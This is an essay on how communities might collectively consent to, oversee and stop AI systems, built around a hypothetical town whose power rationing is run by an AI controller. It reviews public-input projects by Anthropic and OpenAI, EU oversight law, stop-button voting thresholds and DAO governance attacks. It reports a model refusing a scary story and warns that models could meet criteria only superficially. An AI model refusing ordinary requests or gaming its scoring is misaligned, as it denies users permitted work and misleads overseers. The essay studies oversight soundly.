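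The scores also came from surveys about hypothetical policies. In Boston, parents showed what they thought of the school timetable by signing petitions and filling hearings. A better test of losers' consent would be to follow people after a real defeat and see whether they complain, leave the scheme or take part again. On a rationed grid, even obedience would reveal little, because a household can't use power that has been switched off.

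Some participants wanted a way to revise or repeal the proposals, which the system did not offer. Their demand seems fair. Discussion helps the medical households if they describe a night without power and the town then guarantees them six hours of power. If they get plan B with a sympathetic explanation instead, the discussion mainly helps the operator, which will receive fewer complaints.

### Assemblies that consent for everyone

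Kyi and colleagues propose a *consent assembly*, a randomly selected panel that would decide whether companies may use a whole population's personal data for a particular purpose. A company or regulator would submit a request, and a neutral body such as a data protection authority would run the assembly. Members would hear from the company and from independent experts, then accept the request, reject it or accept it with conditions. The assembly would pass on a recommendation only if at least 75 per cent of members agreed.

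In one invented case, several platforms want to sell users' photographs to an AI start-up. The platforms can't ask everyone individually, because many people in the pictures never had an account. An assembly refuses permission because users could not have foreseen this use when they accepted the original terms. In another, an assembly lets websites collect data to improve their design, but not to run experiments with advertising or make pages more addictive.

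Conditional acceptance would suit the town well. An assembly could permit the controller on condition that every household with medical equipment gets at least six hours of power. Kyi and colleagues would also convene a new assembly, with different members, whenever the technology or the law changed. This would give the group something like a patient's right to withdraw consent.

They acknowledge that their proposal would reduce individual choice, take time to set up and give companies something new to manipulate. As partial remedies, they suggest a neutral organiser, a right for individuals to opt out, and separate assemblies for groups with special needs. An opt-out can work for data, because a company can often leave out one person's records, but it can't work for a single rationing plan. A separate assembly might give the 18 medical households the common voice they lack, but the town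 would still need a rule for when the two assemblies disagreed.

The proposal is an exercise in speculative design, with no trial behind it.

### Predicting absent people's votes

Most residents will never sit on a panel, and many won't vote. An AI stand-in could estimate what they would choose. Gudiño-Rosero tested this with Brazilian volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of the volunteers' choices predicted their remaining choices better than a simple rule that assumed people always backed their own side's candidate. Adding the predictions to a random sample of choices also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone.

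Predicting how absent people would vote can also help minorities. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) studied groups that vote repeatedly under rules meant to give everyone a turn at winning. These rules work badly when people miss votes. When stand-ins that had learned from absent members' past votes voted in their place, influence was more equal and minorities got their way more regularly. A resident who works nights might reasonably prefer an imperfect stand-in to having no influence.

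However, the errors can fall heavily on particular groups. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, profiles of real American voters and asked how each person had voted. Both models were right about 85 per cent of the time on the 5,141 profiles for the 2020 election. The table shows how far their estimates of the Democratic share were from the share voters reported.

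| Voters in 2020 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (size of error) | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Men | 10.6 too low | 2.7 too low |
| No education beyond high school | 10.8 too low | 6.3 too low |
| Black | within 1 point | within 1 point |
| Native American | 13.5 too high | 13.6 too high |

The figure for Native American voters is the least precise because it is based on only 89 people. The exaggeration of differences between men and women was more consistent, appearing in all three elections the researchers studied.

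Asking a model five times and taking the majority answer did not help, because the model usually made the same mistake each time. Telling Claude not to under-represent a voter's racial or ethnic community raised its error for Native American voters from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Removing gender from the profiles reduced the gender errors, but removing race made the racial errors worse. A designer could not have known which details to remove without checking the predictions against real votes.

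A model with 85 per cent accuracy could misclassify 15 of the town's households. If all 15 were medical households that it classified as ordinary, it would predict 97 approvals for plan B. Plan B would then pass a 90 per cent threshold, and the minority would lose its veto.

More personal information can reduce such errors, according to work described in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025). But an operator that can interview every medical household in depth can also ask each one directly whether it accepts plan B.

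Letting people correct the AI agents that represent them is a sensible safeguard, but few may use it. On Habermolt, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes and can then join discussions without them. A weekly email invites users to check something the agent has done. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of 91 users had revised an opinion their agent submitted. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. By Simmons's test, their silence would count as consent only if they knew someone was asking for it.

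The unattended agents also sounded alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Flechtner reports a similar problem in 1,980 simulated discussions, each among five AI agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The AI groups began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, and their views then spread further apart, whereas people's views usually move closer together. AI stand-ins are therefore a poor substitute for a panel of residents, even if their discussion is polite and well argued.

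Better models would reduce some of these errors, but even a perfect prediction would establish only hypothetical consent. A doctor, for example, still has to ask for a patient's consent to an operation even after correctly predicting that the patient will agree.

A resident who deliberately appoints an agent, knows what it may decide and can dismiss it has given real permission, as when appointing a proxy for a meeting. The agent's authority comes from that appointment, not from the accuracy of its predictions, so a model that an operator builds for people who never replied has no such authority. Its output could help the operator decide which households to visit, starting with those that are hardest to predict.

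## What happened when AI developers asked the public to set the rules?

A developer that wants to know which rules people would accept can ask them instead of predicting their answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each asked about 1,000 people how a chatbot should behave. Both companies kept the final decision. The projects show what can happen to public opinion when developers try to build it into an AI system, although neither project governed a shared resource such as electricity.

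### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic was training Claude with a *constitution*, a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." A small group of developers had chosen the principles, partly from sources like the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public for a second constitution and trained a model on it.

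A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which its tools did not track. Participants also had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted a lot of spam. The filter probably excluded many people with little interest in AI. The researchers thought it would do little harm because 58 per cent of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT, but hearing of a product is much easier than reading about it and discussing it.

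The participants used a version of Polis to vote on one another's short statements. The researchers wrote 21 starting statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. It considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because changing a constitution could not give the chatbot a way to report anything. That was a sensible technical judgement, but it limited the public to rules that the company's existing training method could handle.

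The software found two opinion groups, and each statement's score was the product of their rates of agreement with it. To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, found 95, and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 per cent agreement in both groups.

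They chose the number 95 because training seemed more likely to work with a constitution of familiar length, not because they had estimated how much agreement counts as consent. The scores were also approximate. The surviving statements received at most 139 votes each on average, and a statement just below the cutoff could easily have scored above it with different voters.

A score based on two groups can also fail to reflect a smaller one. Suppose the software divided the town's 100 households into two groups of 50, with nine medical households in each. Plan B would score 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67, and miss the cut-off. If the town had only 14 medical households, seven in each group, B would score 0.74 and pass.

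Some statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because few people liked them. Others failed because the two groups disagreed about them. These included a statement that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The constitution includes neither, so it leaves open the main political question the researchers put to the participants.

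The team merged similar statements and reworded the rest as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles, which shared about half their ideas with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles were also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

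### How the public's model behaved

The training method, *constitutional AI*, has a model compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in training. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
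|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows give scores that work like chess ratings, based on people's comparisons of the models' answers. A 22-point lead means raters would choose the answer from Anthropic's version as more harmless about 53 per cent of the time. The difference was barely statistically significant.

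The public's model showed less social bias than the developer's in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, religion and disability. Both models reflected the opinions of liberal Americans better than those of conservative ones, and the public's constitution did not narrow the gap, even though a representative sample of people had written it. The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

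None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way of measuring this. Their examples suggest that it did, sometimes too literally. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. The public's constitution also includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary," and when they asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused while the other wrote one.

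Most participants probably did not want to ban ghost stories. They may have been thinking of threats, or of an AI that frightens people about its own plans. The researchers suggest showing future participants examples of how a model behaves, so they can connect an abstract principle with its effects. That would bring their votes closer to informed consent.

The model was an experiment, but it had a small effect on Anthropic's products. Anthropic chose which of the project's principles to adopt. According to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, it added one to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights.

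### How OpenAI compared people's views with its own rules

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the *Model Spec*. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) presented a major update based partly on feedback from outside the company. OpenAI said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future and was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

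OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, examined how far people already agreed with the company's rules, whereas Anthropic's participants had started almost from scratch. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

The participants each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four possible replies to each prompt and gave their reasons. A reasoning model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

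Some of that agreement may have come from the ranking model's earlier training on data about human preferences instead of from the rules. As with the votes in the investment game, people can rank one reply above another without approving of the rule behind it or accepting that OpenAI should write it.

The disagreements were mostly about whether the model should produce political, sexual or graphic content, or criticize pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into edits to the Model Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and tested whether the changes brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, then used a reasoning model to check whether participants' written reasons supported them.

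The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read a million people's explanations, so a larger exercise would rely more on the automated method, which participants would also find harder to check.

Some proposals only clarified an ambiguous rule, while others changed a principle. OpenAI reviewed all of them internally, then adopted some, deferred some, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports changes to the guidance on political content. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

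OpenAI was also less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users cannot change, whereas a user who dislikes a default can usually ask for something else.

### What the written criteria predicted

OpenAI's participants had also said what they wanted a good reply to do, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these answers into a public dataset. After ranking four replies to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). They could then write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. Dong and colleagues tested their veto rules on cases from it.

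The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict with one another, and it includes neither of those requests. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the group's dominant views.

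To score a reply with the full version, they multiplied the average rating of each criterion it met by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated that criterion, then added up the results. A criterion that 16 people rated at an average of 5 therefore counted as much as one that a single person rated at 10. This seems a fair way to limit the influence of one enthusiast. However, participants never saw the criteria that other participants had written, so each of those had only one rating. The ready-made criteria could collect many ratings, so the formula could give an advantage to whoever wrote them.

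The researchers then tested the scores on new replies to 140 of the prompts. They asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank three replies to each prompt. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores were better at predicting the group's combined ranking, matching it on 75 or 76 per cent of pairs.

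The second figure is higher because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement among individuals. A developer could therefore predict a crowd fairly well while often being wrong about the people in it. A medical household would care more about errors in predicting individuals.

CoVal's main use so far is to show which criteria a model's reply fails to meet. People can argue about whether those criteria are any good, but the project did not include a decision on any rule. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that there is no single correct way to combine them. They also warn that a model trained to raise its score might learn to meet the criteria only superficially.

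### Who wrote the rules in force in 2026

The Collective Intelligence Project has extended its work beyond the United States with *Global Dialogues*, a series of surveys that each ask roughly 1,000 people in dozens of countries what they want from AI. The surveys can reveal concerns that an American sample would miss. But participants have no power over a model unless a developer decides to act on the results.

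Two company documents have more influence on how current chatbots behave. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long essay on the character and values it wants Claude to have. In describing how it drafted the essay, Anthropic mentions comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote.

OpenAI's process for writing its Model Spec is partly open. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI also says that many changes since the first version have come from public feedback, including online forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input.

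The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is organised around five values, such as minimising harm and being faithful to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries within which developers, and then users, direct the model. The article says OpenAI will keep learning from feedback, but mentions no new survey, assembly or vote.

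Some of the public's earlier edits may well survive in the new version of the Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is essentially unchanged, and the Model Spec is still the only source of the highest-level instructions, which no developer or user can override.

### Consultation and power

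Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed the *Democracy Levels* framework in 2024 to compare efforts like these by how much power over a decision has moved from a single authority, such as a company, to a democratic process. At the low end, the company decides alone or treats the public's views as advice. Further up, the company must follow the result. At the top, people also control the process, including which questions it considers.

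| Project | Who set the questions | What the public supplied | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers at first, then also participants | Statements and votes | Researchers for the experiment, Anthropic for its products |
| Collective alignment | OpenAI | Rankings and reasons | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| CoVal | OpenAI | Ratings and written criteria | No decision to make |

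By this standard, all three were consultations. Collective Constitutional AI went furthest, because the researchers used a published formula to select the statements and trained a model on the result. Participants could see their votes take effect without anyone at Anthropic having to approve each line. But they had no right to have that model released, and the company was free to use one of the 75 principles and ignore the rest.

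Critics of consultation think it can be worse than nothing. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on public policy, arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs. She put consultation on the fourth rung and classed it as tokenism. She wrote that participation is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" if it doesn't redistribute power, and that it lets those in charge claim they considered every side. Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar case about machine learning in 2020, warning of "participation-washing".

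The 80 per cent figure shows how this could happen without anyone lying. OpenAI summarised its finding as people around the world largely agreeing with the Model Spec. Someone who read only that summary might think the participants had endorsed the document, when they had never seen it. A power company could similarly ask residents about a few well-chosen shortages, then announce that most of the town agreed with its controller.

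The developers were fairly candid about the problem. Huang and colleagues write that invoking the public's will is a serious responsibility, and that their method could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limits of its study, because people find it hard to interpret a process with many automated parts. Both projects published their data, so outsiders can check the work. This openness is a good reason to trust the researchers, but it doesn't give participants any more power.

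OpenAI had reasons for making the final decision itself. Participants ranked replies to particular prompts by their own preferences, without being asked to consider whether a permissive rule on political content could allow mass manipulation. They could say whether they liked an erotic reply without weighing children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent. Reviewers also had to consider whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. The 1,000 participants, who could all read English, were also a small and unrepresentative sample of humanity.

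These arguments support letting the company stop dangerous changes, but they are less convincing as a case for it also choosing the prompts, interpreting the answers and reviewing the proposals internally. The study's design caused many of the gaps in participants' knowledge. A citizens' assembly could hear from experts on manipulation and weigh that risk itself. If a company still refused the assembly's recommendation, it could be required to publish its reasons.

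OpenAI's more principled argument is that training its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. These are good reasons to keep models from deciding such things. But the worry about relying on OpenAI's own view applies to the Model Spec too, since a company that writes rules nobody else can override is making some of those choices for other people.

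OpenAI's best reply is that users need less control over how it writes its rules, because most of the rules are defaults that users can change, and users can also choose another chatbot.

### From a chatbot's manners to a power cut

OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, so it lets people personalise their chatbots. One user can have a blunt assistant while a neighbour has a gentle one. A town with a rationed grid can't settle its disagreement this way, because the west side can't have plan A while the medical households have plan C.

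A chatbot's good manners also aren't a limited resource, since being honest with one person doesn't stop it from being honest with the next. This helps explain why Americans from both opinion groups could agree on 95 ideas. They disagreed about statements on the common good and individual liberty, which are much closer to what a town has to decide in a shortage. A process that leaves out whatever divides people can still produce a usable constitution for a chatbot, but it would leave out most of what has to be decided about a power grid.

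Suppose nearly every household in the town endorsed two principles, "provide as many hours of power as possible" and "protect people who depend on medical equipment". Both would easily pass the cut-off, but plan B best satisfies the first and violates the second. Huang and colleagues didn't rank their principles and left the trade-offs to the model. They say that in practice these trade-offs would need much more human input. If the town did the same, whether a ventilator had power would depend on the training process, even though residents had written the whole constitution.

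People might also answer less honestly about how to share power. Few people gain anything by pretending to want a friendlier chatbot, but west households would again have a reason to answer strategically. Screening participants for familiarity with AI would be harder to defend, because someone who has never discussed chatbots still loses power when the controller cuts it.

It is easier to check whether a grid follows its rules than whether a chatbot does. Anyone with a meter can check whether a household received six hours of electricity, but there is no reliable test of whether a chatbot's reply is as respectful as its constitution requires. Before the vote, the town could also apply a proposed rule to records of past shortages and show each household what would have happened to it. A family would then learn that a principle had a "scary story" problem before losing any power because of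 it.

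## How could the people affected overrule the system together?

When software on a power grid goes wrong, normally only the operator's staff can stop it. Residents can complain or sign petitions, as Boston's parents did, but that won't help a household whose power is due to go off this evening. If residents want to overrule an AI controller together, they have to agree before a shortage on who can stop it and what will run the grid while it is off.

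### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. The company or agency using the system chooses the overseers. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop with a button or similar control. They must also be able to guard against *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

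The article requires joint human control only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. In that case, nobody may normally act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article does not require a second person's confirmation for cutting off a neighbourhood's electricity.

The Austrian regulator RTR explains that infrastructure software counts as high-risk only if it is a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Digital Omnibus, a set of EU amendments published on EUR-Lex, excludes systems used solely to optimise performance without affecting safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The draft guidance in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treats software that adjusts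 traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic flow or forecasts demand on a grid. The town's controller would probably count as high-risk because a mistake could cut off a ventilator, though a utility might argue that it only optimises performance.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure of this kind, because the technical standards and some of the national enforcement authorities were late. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that switched on its controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 14.

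The rest of the Act gives affected people even less. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the risks to each, and how people can complain. Critical infrastructure is exempt, and the Omnibus left that exemption in place. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, but it has the same exemption. According to the law firm Steptoe, a household that loses power can still complain to the national market surveillance authority if it has grounds to think someone has broken the Act. None of these provisions lets affected people stop a system themselves, alone or together.

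### The case for one operator

There are good reasons to leave the stop button with one operator. Control room staff can act within seconds, and they know how switching off one line affects the others. After a failure, a regulator can also tell who was in charge. If nine residents share control and five must agree, each can say afterwards that they would have stopped the system if four others had joined.

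The main argument against a single operator is that its interests may differ from the residents'. A utility that has spent millions on a controller and promised savings to its investors has a reason to dismiss a serious fault as a minor early problem. Its engineers may see the danger but hesitate to report it because the utility pays their salaries. A regulator can come to share the outlook of the industry it supervises, which political scientists call *capture*. Someone with sole control of the system could also abuse it, for example by favouring a neighbourhood before an election.

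Bachmann and colleagues exclude the company that controls an AI system from their list of stakeholders because the company already decides how the system works. By the same reasoning, the company shouldn't be the only judge of whether the system has failed.

Speed and expertise matter most during a fault, and a conflict of interest does the most damage afterwards, when someone has to decide what went wrong and whether to restart. It seems best to let the operator keep its stop button and give residents a second one that the operator can't disable.

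### Nine people and one stop button

Suppose the town elects nine *stewards*, residents who can vote to stop the controller. Any one of them, acting alone, would miss 20 per cent of faults and would stop the controller in 10 per cent of cases where it was working properly.

If stopping takes five votes, the town misses a fault only when four or fewer stewards notice it. If the stewards' errors are independent, the probability of that is:

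sum over k from 0 to 4 of C(9, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(9 − k) = 0.0196

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the nine stewards. A similar sum gives 0.0009 as the chance that five or more raise a false alarm at once.

| Votes needed, out of nine | Faults missed | Wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.001% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 0.006% |
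| 7 | 26% | 0.0003% |
| 9 | 87% | almost never |

The reduction in wrongful stops matters because faults are rare. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 shortages involve a fault. A lone steward would catch eight of them but stop a healthy controller 99 times, and residents would soon want to take the button away. If five of nine stewards had to agree, they would catch 9.8 on average and wrongly stop the controller less than once. Lowering the threshold to four would cause about 45 more wrongful stops for each extra fault caught. That would be worthwhile only if missing a fault was at least 45 times as bad as a wrongful stop, which it might well be if the fault could kill someone.

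The stewards also have to be reachable, because a voting threshold that works well when they are all in a meeting could fail at night, when few can respond. If each steward can respond in time on only 60 per cent of occasions, a rule requiring five of nine votes would miss 55 per cent of faults. Requiring three votes would reduce that to 11 per cent, with wrongful stops at 1.4 per cent.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Suppose all nine stewards watch the same screen, and 10 per cent of faults never appear on it. Each steward still notices 80 per cent of faults overall, but a five-of-nine vote now misses about 10 per cent of them instead of 2, and no voting threshold can bring that below 10. If half of each steward's false alarms come from one bad sensor they all rely on, the group will wrongly stop the controller about 5 per cent of the time, over 50 times as often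 as before. If the nine see the same data and always react the same way, they are no better than one steward.

Relying only on data from the controller would be particularly risky for the stewards, because a fault in the controller could also hide the evidence that something is wrong. Some stewards should get their information elsewhere, such as from household meters or records of ambulance calls.

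Stewards may also disagree about what counts as a fault. If the town divides the nine seats in proportion to its three groups, the west side gets four, the east side three and the medical households two. If plan B left ventilators without mains power for nine hours, the other seven stewards could still think the controller was working as intended. The town could therefore let the two medical stewards stop the controller on one narrow ground, such as a breach of a six-hour guarantee. If both had to agree, they would catch 64 per cent of breaches and raise false alarms 1 per cent of the time. If either could act alone, they would catch 96 per cent of breaches but raise false alarms 19 per cent of the time.

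### Stopping, restarting and changing the aim

Stopping a faulty controller an hour late could kill someone, while restarting a healthy one an hour late usually means only some lost efficiency, so it makes sense to require fewer votes to stop the controller than to restart it. The gap also prevents one wavering steward from switching the controller on and off.

Changing the controller's aim should require a vote of all residents and the highest threshold, because it reopens the question of who gets power and is rarely urgent. If the same five stewards could stop the controller and then give it a new aim, they could use an authority meant for safety to get their way on rationing.

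High thresholds can be abused too. If restarting the controller takes seven votes, any three stewards can keep it off and demand something in return for their votes. If stopping it took seven votes, an operator that wanted to keep a faulty controller running would need to win over only three stewards.

A low threshold for stopping the system also makes sense only if stopping it is safe, but something else then has to ration the power. If the town fell back on plan A, stopping plan B would give 63 households more hours, even if the controller had been working perfectly. The west side and the medical households together have six of the nine stewards, enough to stop plan B, and all six would have a reason to find a fault.

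A better fallback is a simple, non-learning program that continues the plan the town last approved. Nobody then gains hours from a stop. But this won't help if the approved plan is the problem, so any guaranteed minimum for medical equipment should apply whether the controller is on or off. The operator's staff also need to practise running the grid without the controller, because people will be afraid to use the stop button if nobody has run it that way for five years.

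### A fast stop and a slower review

Some harms happen too quickly for any vote, so software has to check for them. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes an architecture for AI agents that checks each action, before or while it happens, against rules that allow no exceptions, and refers some other decisions to a person. How long that person has to answer depends on how long the action remains reversible. In the town, cutting power to a ventilator with a four-hour battery is reversible for at most four hours, so a person would have to respond well before then. If nobody did, the safe choice would be to restore the power.

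In a simulated purchasing task, Besanson's design never broke an absolute rule when the software could test the rule exactly, but violations appeared when the checks made mistakes. The design also can't supply a rule that nobody thought of. Besanson notes that a check that misses a kind of harm leaves the system "auditable against the wrong specification".

The town could combine these checks with human decisions on a timetable:

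- Within seconds, software blocks any cut that would break the six-hour guarantee.
- Within minutes, the operator or five stewards can stop the controller, and the fallback program takes over.
- Within three days, whoever stopped it publishes the reasons and the data, and the other side replies.
- Within a month, a panel of residents decides whether to restart the controller, change it or retire it.

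The town also needs a rule for what happens if the panel misses its deadline. The operator gains from delay if the controller restarts automatically, while the controller's opponents gain if it stays off. Keeping it off seems better because the operator holds most of the evidence and can do more to speed up the review.

Expiry dates apply the same idea to the whole arrangement. If permission lapses every two years, the operator and its supporters have to make the case for renewing it, instead of opponents having to organise a campaign to withdraw it.

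Residents could also agree in advance on conditions that would suspend the controller early. Bachmann and colleagues similarly propose that stakeholders set binding thresholds for a system before it goes into use. They suggest choosing numerical thresholds by methods based on the median, which give extreme answers little influence. Suppose the town asks how many wrongful cuts in a year should suspend the controller. West households answer ten, east households five and medical households one. The median is five, and would still be five if the medical households exaggerated and answered zero.

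A recall vote would let residents dismiss a steward or replace the operator. California, for example, must hold a recall election for its governor if the number of voters who sign a petition equals 12 per cent of the votes cast in the last election for that office. Under a similar rule, 12 of the town's households could force a vote. The 18 medical households could do this alone, but they would need 33 others to win. Recall is therefore useful against an operator that neglects everybody, but it does little for a small neglected group if the operator serves the rest of the town well.

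### Overriding automated common funds

Investors have already tested joint control of automated systems that hold money. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a shared fund whose rules run as software on a blockchain, a record copied across many computers. Members usually vote in proportion to the digital tokens they own. These systems follow fixed code and don't learn, but they carry out decisions automatically.

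The best-known case is The DAO, a fund that raised about $150 million in 2016 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. That June, an attacker found that the software paid out withdrawals before updating the account balance. The attacker repeated the withdrawal request to move about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, into a separate account. The fund's rules froze the money there for about four weeks, which left time to respond.

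Ethereum's developers first planned a limited change that would have kept the stolen money frozen, but they dropped it when researchers found a security flaw in it. They then proposed a *hard fork*, a change to the shared record that would return the money to investors. In an informal poll weighted by how much ether each voter held, about 87 per cent of the vote supported the fork, but the voters held only about 5 per cent of all ether. On 20 July, most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted the new version. A minority refused because they thought nobody should rewrite the record, even to undo a theft, and kept the old version going as Ethereum Classic.

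The override worked in that investors could recover their money. But the poll was not binding, and its low turnout made it poor evidence of what most owners wanted. The decision depended on which software people chose to run. The case is also a poor model for a power grid, because the losers could leave with a complete copy of the system. If the west side lost a vote, it could not copy the power station and carry on under plan A.

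In April 2022, an attacker used an emergency override to rob the common fund of Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. People who deposited assets could vote on the project's rules. The override let two-thirds of the voting power pass a proposal and carry it out immediately, provided the proposal was at least a day old. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's assets. A day later, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan. The project lost about $180 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

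A two-thirds threshold offered no protection when someone could borrow the votes for a few seconds. The waiting period applied to the proposal, not to the votes. Counting only the votes people held before the proposal appeared would have prevented the attack, and a delay between the vote and the transfer would have given members time to respond. One vote per household avoids this problem because residents can't borrow extra households. But a company whose software agents voted on behalf of 60 of the town's households could still gain a majority that nobody had intended to give it.

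Even without an attack, a few people often hold most of the power in these organisations. The analysis firm Chainalysis reported in 2022 that, across ten major DAOs, less than 1 per cent of token holders had 90 per cent of the voting power. In the same year, the computer scientists Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer also found heavy concentration in three prominent DAOs, though the largest voters rarely overturned what the rest of the community wanted. That is mildly reassuring about the votes that took place, but members who knew they couldn't win may not have proposed anything.

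### A licence that residents renew

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a form of joint control meant to prevent this dominance by wealth. At regular intervals, verified residents would decide whether an AI agent may keep running. Each would hold some of a special currency that the agent itself can't own, and could spend it to authorise the agent or to halt it. The strength of each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

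strength = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

Five supporters who each give 4 units have a combined strength of (5 × 2)², or 100. One opponent who gives 36 units has a strength of 36, and loses despite giving more than the five supporters combined.

The agent may start only if its supporters' strength exceeds its opponents' by a set margin, and it may continue with a smaller margin. If each of the town's 100 households gives one unit, a margin of 3,000 requires 65 supporters to start the controller, and a margin of 1,000 requires 55 to keep it running. With 60 supporters, the controller could therefore continue if it was already running but could not start if it was off. The agent also needs a minimum level of support, and no vote can raise its separately certified safety limit.

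An approval is a signed digital licence with a computing budget and an expiry date. The chips that run the agent would check the licence themselves and stop when it ran out. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, because residents who refused to renew the licence wouldn't have to persuade the operator to stop the agent. A lost vote would lead to a pause and a review with due process, not an instant shutdown.

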